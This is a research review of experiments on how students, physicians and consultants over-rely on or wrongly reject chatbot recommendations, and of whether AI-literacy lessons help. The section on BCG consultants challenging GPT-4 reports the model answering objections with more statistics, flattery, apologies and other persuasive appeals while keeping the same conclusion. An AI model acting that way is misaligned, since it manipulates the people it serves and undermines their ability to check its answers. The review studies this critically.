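*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports results from 36 students in their last year of school, each randomly assigned to read one of two texts. The control text described what ChatGPT is good for and took about a minute to read. The longer text began the same way, then explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on prompts and listed ChatGPT's weaknesses. It included screenshots of real errors, such as one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text.

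Everyone then worked on eight maths contest puzzles written for pupils about five years younger. For each puzzle, students saw a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution and decided whether to use it. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. Some errors were easy to see. One solution gave an object's weight as minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still adopted its answer.

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

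| | Control text | Text on workings and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Answers sorted correctly (of 8) | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant (p = 0.025). For wrong answers, the paper reports a p-value of 0.236, which matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give about 0.47. With a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, the text may have changed the adoption of wrong answers by anything from a 27-point decrease to a 13-point increase.

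The fall in d′ is just as uncertain. The two groups had only 17 and 19 students, and each student judged only four answers of each kind. The drop of 0.36 has a margin of error of roughly 0.7, so the data don't show that the text made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they do make a large improvement unlikely.

If the office worker flagged answers at these rates and checked every flagged one, the text would slightly increase the time spent on checks and rework with a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, from 400 minutes per 100 answers to 407. With a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time, the total would rise from 92 minutes to 140.

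General distrust of ChatGPT remains a plausible explanation for the text's effect. Puppart and Aru doubt it, because distrust should also have led students to adopt fewer wrong answers. But students did adopt fewer, by 7 points, and the sample is too small to show that this drop was really smaller than the 18-point rise in rejected right answers. If the text had only made students more inclined to reject any answer, and left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones unchanged (d′ = 0.73), they would have rejected about 58% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. They actually rejected 51% and 37%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

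### Why the text may have spread distrust

The longer text warned that ChatGPT sometimes gets even simple maths and logic problems wrong. All eight puzzles were maths or logic problems, so the warning gave students a reason to doubt every answer without helping them identify the wrong ones. The text also advised students to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning and verify facts elsewhere. This advice was of little use to students looking at a screenshot of a puzzle that ChatGPT had already answered step by step.

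Many students also couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. Those who rejected a wrong answer then chose from four other answers, one of which was right. They picked the right one in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A lesson can hardly teach students to recognise a wrong solution to a problem they can't follow.

The test may exaggerate the harm, though. Students who declined to use ChatGPT's answer got to work on the puzzle alone, so some of the additional rejections may have been reasonable attempts to check the answer. But Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options, to stop students from solving every puzzle on their own and then picking the same answer. If ChatGPT was right, a student who reached the same result could no longer choose it, and they counted the rejection as underreliance.

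There is little sign that the text made students think harder. Those who read it took an average of 1.56 minutes per decision, compared with 1.64 in the control group. Puppart and Aru link overreliance to fast thinking, pointing out that students who spent longer on the wrong answers adopted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41). However, students who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them (0.35). Together, the correlations suggest that slower students were more inclined to reject any answer, not that they were better at judging which were right.

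The researchers also excluded five students for spending less than 30 seconds on the longer text. This removed the most careless readers from only one group, so if it affected the comparison, it probably made the lesson look more effective than it was.

### A two-hour workshop in France

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop and 40 had received no training. The workshop explained why chatbots invent facts, repeat biases and tend to agree with their users. Pupils also predicted, tested and revised chatbot answers. They learned to give a chatbot enough context, ask follow-up questions and consider whether its answers were plausible.

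Two days later, pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science exercises with the help of a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each exercise sheet suggested a prompt. Three of the prompts contained the details the chatbot needed, while the other three left some out and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Nobody told the pupils this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

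| | No training | Workshop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% | 0.044 |
| Follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% | < 0.001 |
| d′ for telling good prompts from underspecified ones | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.150 |
| Final score (of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 | 0.040 |

The first row suggests better judgment, since the two groups did not differ reliably on good prompts. But a significant difference for only one kind of prompt doesn't prove that the workshop affected the two kinds differently. The interaction, which tests this, was not significant (p = 0.224), and neither was the gain in d′. Trained pupils also accepted fewer prompts overall, so they may just have become more reluctant to use someone else's prompt.

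The follow-up questions are stronger evidence. Trained pupils asked them about twice as often as untrained pupils after accepting an underspecified prompt, but no more often after accepting a good one, so they asked the extra questions where they were needed. After underspecified prompts, asking follow-up questions was also associated with final answers about 5 points better on the 20-point scale among trained pupils, but not among untrained pupils. Better pupils may ask more questions, but that alone would not explain why the link appeared in only one group.

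Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop may have done more to help students act on the problems they noticed than to help them notice problems. That would make it a useful complement to warnings, since the beginners in *Vibe Visualizing* suspected that ChatGPT's charts contained errors but rarely checked them.

The workshop may also have reduced the harm from false alarms, in which pupils replaced a good prompt with their own. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points lower when they did this than when they kept the prompt. Trained pupils scored no lower, perhaps because they knew what a prompt had to contain.

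### Accepting a prompt and accepting an answer

The French results are less informative about reliance on wrong answers than the Estonian ones, because accepting a prompt is a decision about what to ask, not whether to believe the reply. Pupils could spot what was missing from an underspecified prompt by comparing it with the exercise sheet, but an invented revenue figure looks complete.

A follow-up question may well fix an answer that is vague because the prompt was vague, but asking one is not the same as verifying the answer. A chatbot that has invented a figure may respond by defending it or inventing a source for it.

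The study's closest measure of reliance is the pupils' judgment of whether each answer was correct. Trained pupils' judgments differed more between answers to good prompts and answers to underspecified ones than untrained pupils' judgments did (p = 0.012). This is encouraging, because good prompts generally produced better answers. But the comparison groups answers by prompt quality, so it doesn't show how often pupils accepted wrong answers.

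The two groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers assigned pupils by class timetable, not individually at random, and had no measure of their ability in science. Roughly a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) were absent on the day of the test, near the end of the school year. If the absent pupils were less motivated than the rest, the workshop group would look better even if the workshop had no effect. The researchers also excluded another 19 pupils who did not finish the exercises.

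The difference in final scores is fragile too. It was significant in the rank-based test that Clerc and colleagues used, but an ordinary comparison of the two averages would give a p-value of about 0.10. The difference in follow-up questions is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, though the classes could already have differed in ways that contributed to it.

### What pupils thought they had learned

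Asking pupils how much they had learned would have been a poor way to evaluate either lesson. Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which took up several pages of the text. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may have already known about these. But the control group, whose text mentioned no limitations or risks, still gave an average rating of 2.77 out of 4 to the statement that their text had left them better informed about ChatGPT's limitations and risks.

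In France, pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and skills with AI were almost uncorrelated with their final scores (r = 0.01), and the workshop barely changed those ratings. Adults seem to have similar trouble judging themselves. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and that those who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident. A lesson that leaves people feeling competent could even increase their overconfidence.

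### Other short lessons

Puppart and Aru report that two earlier texts had better results than the Estonian one. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text warning people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from significantly reduced overreliance. Blanket distrust could also produce that reduction, but the text did at least describe a condition under which errors become more likely.

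Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI literacy, about as long as the Estonian one, reduced both overreliance and underreliance, as should happen if readers got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is the strongest reason not to conclude from the Estonian result that reading can't work. Puppart and Aru note that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems used in earlier experiments, which might explain why their text did less.

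Some newer trials tested lessons on related skills. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) randomly assigned people to read specific tips on spotting AI-generated images, general media literacy tips or no tips. The specific tips helped. However, AI-generated images may contain visible flaws, whereas many of a chatbot's factual errors have no visible sign.

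In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images in a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. The main outcomes were whether people intended to ask ChatGPT about lower-risk and higher-risk health problems. Such a lesson could prevent some harm by discouraging people from asking higher-risk questions, but these outcomes don't show how people would treat the answers they got.

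### Practice, content or chance

Small samples account for part of the apparent conflict between the Estonian and French results. The French pupils accepted 15 percentage points fewer underspecified prompts after the workshop. The Estonian students adopted 7 points fewer wrong answers, but the margin of error was 20 points, so the effect could well have been as large as the French one. The contrast is clearer in how pupils treated good material, since the Estonian text increased the rejection of right answers by 18 points, though that increase could have been as small as 2 points.

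Practice could explain whatever difference remains. The French pupils had used a chatbot to practise the habits they later needed, and the spacecraft students who had experienced missed alarms also watched the system more closely than those who had only received a warning. But the workshop lasted almost 30 times as long as the Estonian students spent reading, so its length may have mattered more than the practice. The texts by Chiang and Yin and by Morrill and Noetel worked without any practice. More teaching doesn't guarantee success either, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still followed wrong answers. The French study also doesn't test Komissarov's claim that people have to fall for an error themselves, because its guided exercises had no real consequences.

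The content of the lessons probably mattered at least as much. The French workshop taught pupils to give a chatbot enough context, and the test then included prompts that lacked context. The Estonian text covered a long list of weaknesses, from gender stereotypes to false references, but nothing in it helped pupils tell the four wrong solutions from the four right ones. Morrill and Noetel's result counts somewhat against this explanation, because a general text on AI literacy helped people in both directions. The French test also matched its lesson so closely that it doesn't show whether the lesson would help with other kinds of error.

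Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning students to read or practice for the same amount of time, using either a general list of weaknesses or specific signs of error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point drop in how often students adopt wrong answers, they would need about 250 students per group if scores varied as much as they did in Estonia. They would also have to retest the students weeks later. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that a test after two days can't show durable learning, and the climate text in the booster experiments lost about half its effect in eight days.

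## Trained physicians and consultants who followed wrong answers

In trials with physicians and management consultants, many followed wrong AI answers despite having longer training than the Estonian students and working in their own field. The students spent about four minutes on their text, and many couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. It is less clear how much harm the AI did to the professionals' work and whether their training helped.

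### Physicians with a 20-hour AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical references and, if they wanted, GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

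Graders scored each case without knowing which group the physician was in. According to the plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
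| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the adjusted loss on them was twice as large, about 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 for the top diagnosis.

About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Bad advice therefore doesn't seem to have discouraged physicians from using the tool, although it did discourage some people in the housing experiment. Perhaps the physicians didn't notice the errors, since nobody told them the correct diagnoses as they worked.

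### What the trial can't show

Every physician in the trial had taken an AI course, so the result shows that trained people remain vulnerable but doesn't show whether training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points on the flawed cases instead of 28. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to add two groups of untrained physicians, one given unaltered advice and one given advice with planted errors. If those groups were as large as the existing ones, the margin of error for the effect of training on the overall loss would be about eight points. Such a trial could detect a reduction from 28 points to 14, but would probably miss one from 20 to 14.

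The trial also had no group that worked without AI. On the flawed cases, one group received wrong advice while the other received GPT-4o's usual advice, which was mostly right. The gap between them therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of good advice.

That benefit may have been large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, 58 trained physicians diagnosed up to six cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. That difference is almost the same as the estimated loss on the flawed cases. The match could be a coincidence, since the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, but it could also mean that physicians given wrong advice did about as well as they would have with no advice.

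The low score without the model also casts some doubt on the claim that trained doctors should be able to spot the planted errors. A physician who can't diagnose a case unaided will have trouble recognising a plausible wrong diagnosis, however good the AI course was.

The same trial also found underreliance. Physicians who could consult the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so they must have overlooked or rejected some of its good advice. A course that only made physicians more suspicious of the model could have widened this gap.

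### A colour for each recommendation

Qazi's team then designed a trial of ChatGPT-5.1 that gives trained physicians help at the moment of decision. Its registration, which Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, reproduces as it stood during recruitment, again describes six cases, three with planted errors. This time both groups receive the errors. When physicians in one group open a recommendation, they also see two cues. The upper one states how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets. The one below it is a colour based on the confidence of an ensemble, a set of models whose judgments are pooled:

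- **Red:** the ensemble's average confidence is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy.
- **Orange:** the confidence is at least as high as the stated accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** the ensemble is unanimous, though a caution still appears.

Physicians can use only the colour to identify which recommendations to examine, but the accuracy figure may also help, as the AI's error rate seemed to in the Spanish experiments with tissue images.

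The same physicians see both the colours and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to any rise in their scores. Separating the effects would take four groups, shown neither cue, only the colours, only the accuracy figure, or both. The scoring does penalise blanket distrust, since a physician who rejects all six recommendations loses points on the three accurate ones. But because half of the recommendations are wrong, that penalty is much smaller than it would be in ordinary use.

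Planted errors may also make the colours look more reliable than they are. If researchers change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, other models can easily disagree with it. But an error that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a misleading case description or a gap in the medical literature, and other models could well make the same error, in which case the colour would be green.

Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and green appears beside 70% of its right recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones. A green recommendation is then wrong about 1.6% of the time. The office worker, who checks only when the chance of error is above 5%, would skip the check. But if a missed error in medicine did as much harm as ten hours of lost work, a three-minute check would be worthwhile at any chance of error above 0.5%, and the physician should check the green recommendations too.

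### When a good cue is wrong

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a different cue, the sources an AI cites. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and answered again.

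The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table covers only questions on which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
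| Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| d′ (calculated from these rates) | 0.34 | 0.99 |

When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians became much more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The colours in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial could have the same effect. A physician who sees green on a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to catch the error than one who sees no colour.

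Even so, paying attention to the sources made sense. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of three physician raters found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. In the 144 supported cases in the table, physicians ended up with 101 right answers, but would have had 121 if they had always followed CORA. If all mistakes are equally serious, they lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

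The study doesn't prove that the sources changed physicians' minds, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random. They told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but those already convinced by the answer may have read the sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

### Consultants and GPT-4 in 2023

Unlike the Pakistani trial, a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) included a group without AI and compared trained and untrained users. The firm had 758 consultants take part, and good performance could count towards their bonuses. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports the full results.

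About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe and wrote plans to market it, a task that suited GPT-4 well. The others had to decide which of a clothing company's three brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong at first. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but crucial details were in interviews with company insiders.

Within each half, one group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the overview as about 30 minutes of training, in which consultants heard about good practice, saw an example and tried GPT-4 on a task they had just completed. Those who went on to the brand case also received something close to prebunking, since they saw an example of GPT-4 failing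 at reasoning and the trainers cautioned them against relying heavily on it for such problems.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time on the brand case | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Quality of the work on the shoe (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

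Both groups with GPT-4 chose the right brand significantly less often than the group without it. Most of the firm's consultants could evidently solve the case on their own, so GPT-4 must have led some of them to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. This is better evidence of harm than the physicians' scores.

It is less certain that the overview made matters worse. Candelon and colleagues write that trained consultants did considerably worse than untrained ones. The gap was 10.6 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 12 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 22-point drop to a tiny improvement. A large benefit is very unlikely. On the shoe tasks, the overview did help, making quality slightly but significantly higher than with GPT-4 alone.

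Candelon and colleagues suggest that training may have made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Trained consultants finished the brand case almost five minutes sooner than untrained ones, which fits this explanation, but they would also have finished sooner if the overview had just taught them to write better prompts. Much of the overview was about getting good output from GPT-4, and consultants who learn to do this may get a more persuasive version of the same wrong answer. Trying GPT-4 on a completed task could have added to the problem if anyone didn't notice that a plausible answer was wrong.

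The brand case was a single task, chosen because GPT-4 would fail at it, so it can't show whether the warning also made consultants reject good advice. The consultants used an April 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may well solve the case. The result is still relevant wherever a newer model gives a convincing wrong answer, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often that happens now.

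### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a later study of 72 BCG consultants who challenged GPT-4's output while working on a similar brand case. The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts and the replies to them. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to produce more statistics in its favour. After further questions, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultants persisted, the replies used a wider range of arguments and appeals.

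The study didn't compare these consultants with others who received neutral replies, so it can't show how many of them the replies persuaded. But it gives a further reason not to count a follow-up question as verification. Rereading the interviews would be a better check. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and training employees to recognise the model's persuasive tactics. Such training resembles the prebunking videos and may have the same limits, because an employee can recognise flattery and still not know which brand to choose.

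### Knowing that a model errs and noticing an error

Professional experience seems to protect people somewhat from following wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

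Experience made little difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave more wrong ratings than correct ones. Their advantage may come from greater skill or from lower trust in the suggestions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted the AI less. If lower trust is the reason, experienced staff may also reject more good advice.

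Unlike a general warning, skill gives professionals an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. In the CORA study, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The chance that it was wrong was between 22% and 35% when a physician's own first answer differed from CORA's, and at most 9% when the two agreed. (The exact figures depend on how often both gave the same wrong answer.) Disagreement was thus two to four times as common when CORA was wrong as when it was right. A cue of this strength would be too weak for the office worker if the model erred only 1% of the time, but a physician deciding on a treatment probably shouldn't ignore it.

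The comparison only works if the professional has formed an independent view. Of the consultants who took the overview, 40% chose the wrong brand, although they knew that GPT-4 could fail at problems like the brand case and most of their colleagues without AI solved it. Knowing that GPT-4 makes mistakes gave them a reason to look for one, but to notice it they had to work through the interviews and see that the details pointed to a different brand. Some may have skipped this work, while others may have read the interviews with GPT-4's answer already in mind, much as some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still followed the false diagnosis.

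Professionals can also miss repeated evidence of an error. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a medicine. Physicians treated the patients and saw results showing that all were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn this.

Training for professionals might therefore work better if it taught a routine, such as writing down a diagnosis before opening the AI's recommendation. The CORA physicians all did this, so their study can't show how much it helped. They still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. The routine also takes some of the time the AI is supposed to save, so a hospital might reasonably require it for a suspected cancer but not for a routine letter.

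## Learning an assistant's accuracy over repeated use

Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, unlike the physicians who saw how their fictitious patients responded to treatment. Whether everyday use preserves an early lesson about AI errors or slowly undoes it therefore depends a good deal on what people can learn from later answers.

### Five conversations with an adviser

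*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn an assistant's accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and said how sure they were of each answer. In the first three experiments, they got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

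The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many people adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
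|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the question people were least sure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: the same | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: a question people had got right and were very sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: the same | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: a question people were very sure about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed a chatbot with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference, and in the third experiment a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four still led 48% of people to abandon a correct answer. That experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because it randomly assigned 420 people to get feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

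All participants in the first two experiments had read a notice, similar to the general warnings on chatbots, that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. About nine in ten of those who got no feedback still followed the chatbot. Neither experiment included a group without the notice, so it may have had some effect.

### Learning whom to trust

In the third experiment, the chatbot's last answer was always wrong. The 67% who followed the previously reliable chatbot therefore gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Of the people who talked to an equally reliable chatbot but got no feedback, 38% did so. People learned from feedback that the chatbot was reliable, which made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

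Following it was reasonable, however. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a chatbot that has just been right four times out of four looks more reliable than one's own judgment. As in Passi and colleagues' example of an AI that almost never errs, relying on the chatbot can be sensible and still look like overreliance in the rare case where it is wrong.

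Feedback seems to have taught people how much to trust the chatbot in general, but not which of its answers to trust. By the first experiment's final conversation, their response bias had changed, but their discrimination between right and wrong answers was still about zero. They adopted the chatbot's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

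People's existing knowledge did help them tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the chatbot's earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. They estimated that people who were 90% sure of their own answer switched to the chatbot's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.5. People who were only 50% sure switched 83% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Most people consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where they are least likely to notice an error.

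Some people resisted wrong answers but still didn't become warier of the chatbot. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, people who disagreed with the always-wrong chatbot gave in 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the always-right one. Yet by the fifth conversation, they followed both equally often. In a survey afterwards, they rated the always-wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Jones and colleagues suggest that people may stick to their own answer without feeling sure enough to blame the adviser until someone else confirms the error.

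### Hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, half the participants saw a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer instead of having a conversation with a chatbot. With feedback, 25% followed the last hint if earlier ones had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Feedback had much the same effect for hints as for the chatbot, which suggests that people were learning how useful a source was rather than building a relationship with it. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people in the final round, compared with 17% for hints.

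In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another participant who was told to argue for a given answer. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. A perfect record raised the chatbot's success in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but raised the human adviser's only from 45% to 51%, an increase that could be due to chance.

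This doesn't show that people trust machines more than experts, because the human advisers often knew no more than the people they advised. Even when arguing for the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot, so their explanations may have kept people from trusting them more even when their record was good.

### High trust from the start

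People readily followed the chatbot before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation switched to its answer. In the first experiment, over four conversations with feedback, agreement fell from 77% to 54% with the chatbot that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% with the one that was always wrong.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in chatbots starts high and is lost, not gained. The high starting point is well supported, but the claim that trust isn't gained seems too strong. In their planned test, the reliable chatbot's success rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant change. But the chatbot was right more often in the first conversations than in the last ones, which inflated the early figure. A fairer comparison, which the researchers made later, found a barely significant rise from 74%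 to 90%. The gap between 67% and 38% in the third experiment also suggests that confirmed successes add to trust. An early warning might therefore lower a new user's trust, and a run of confirmed right answers might then raise it again.

None of the experiments gave anyone such a lesson, so they can't show how long one would last. The five conversations took place in one sitting, and in the first experiment they lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Participants earned no money for correct answers and weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas the office worker could open the annual report. No chatbot in these experiments was wrong 1% or 10% of the time, as an everyday assistant might be. But if people need feedback to notice that an adviser is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice a much lower error rate without it.

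### How silence wears away a warning

Suppose the office worker leaves a lesson believing that the chatbot gets 10% of revenue figures wrong, and believes this as firmly as if they had checked 20 figures and found two wrong. The worker is then too busy to check the next 20 figures, hears no complaints and counts them all as right. The estimated error rate is now 2 in 40, or 5%, the point at which a three-minute check is no longer worth the time. If the chatbot is in fact wrong 10% of the time, about two of those 20 figures were wrong, and finding them would have kept the estimate at 10%.

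Users who discover only a few of a chatbot's errors still overestimate its accuracy. If they discover one error in five, a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time seems to be wrong only 2% of the time. A worker who learns from this record will eventually stop checking, even though checking everything would take half as long as the rework. This is also learned carelessness, but some of the apparent successes are undiscovered errors.

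Checking answers gives users the feedback they otherwise lack. A worker who checks every figure after the lesson will find the errors and keep a realistic estimate of the chatbot's accuracy. If the lesson made them too suspicious, they will learn from the checks that the chatbot is better than they expected. But a worker who discards suspect answers without checking them never learns that most were right. A lesson is therefore more likely to produce lasting, accurate estimates if it gets people to check answers than if it only makes them uneasy.

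Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, observed that people checked less over time. In their experiment, 917 people answered three rounds of three questions about short videos. Some could only watch the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant gave good answers in the first two rounds and mostly false ones in the third.

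Among people with an assistant, the share who watched the relevant part of a video without asking the assistant fell between the first and third rounds, by 10 percentage points for the shortest videos and 6 points for longer ones. The share who only asked the assistant rose by 15 and 17 points, respectively. When the assistant began giving deceptive answers, people who had not watched the relevant part got about 20% of answers right. Those who had watched it did 5 to 9 points worse than people without an assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

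A minority seem to have become suspicious. For the shortest videos, 7.9% of people asked the helpful assistant and then watched the relevant part, compared with 15.7% when the assistant was deceptive. Møller and colleagues attribute the errors partly to trust that people built up while the assistant was helpful. But no group faced a deceptive assistant from the start, so people might have accepted its false answers just as readily in the first round. Growing familiarity with the task, or boredom, could also explain why people watched less.

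### Studies over weeks and months

In Rani, Danry and colleagues' *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2026), 67 people took part in three sessions over a month. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct verdict. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

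The conversations, in which the chatbot told people the right answer and explained it, improved accuracy on the items discussed by an average of 21%. But accuracy on the new items that people judged alone afterwards was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. Accuracy before the conversations, which also measured what people could do by themselves, didn't change significantly.

The study provides stronger evidence that people learned little than that the chatbot made them worse. Everyone used the chatbot, so fatigue or harder items in the last session might explain the decline. Participants also had very little practice, with only four discussed items per session. Seabrooke and colleagues' image training, which did improve discrimination, relied on people learning from many examples. Feedback on a few answers may show people that a chatbot is unreliable without teaching them what its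 errors look like.

Skills can also fade when people stop using them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients may have contributed. If a similar decline affects people who check chatbot answers, they may still remember to check after they have lost the ability to do it well.

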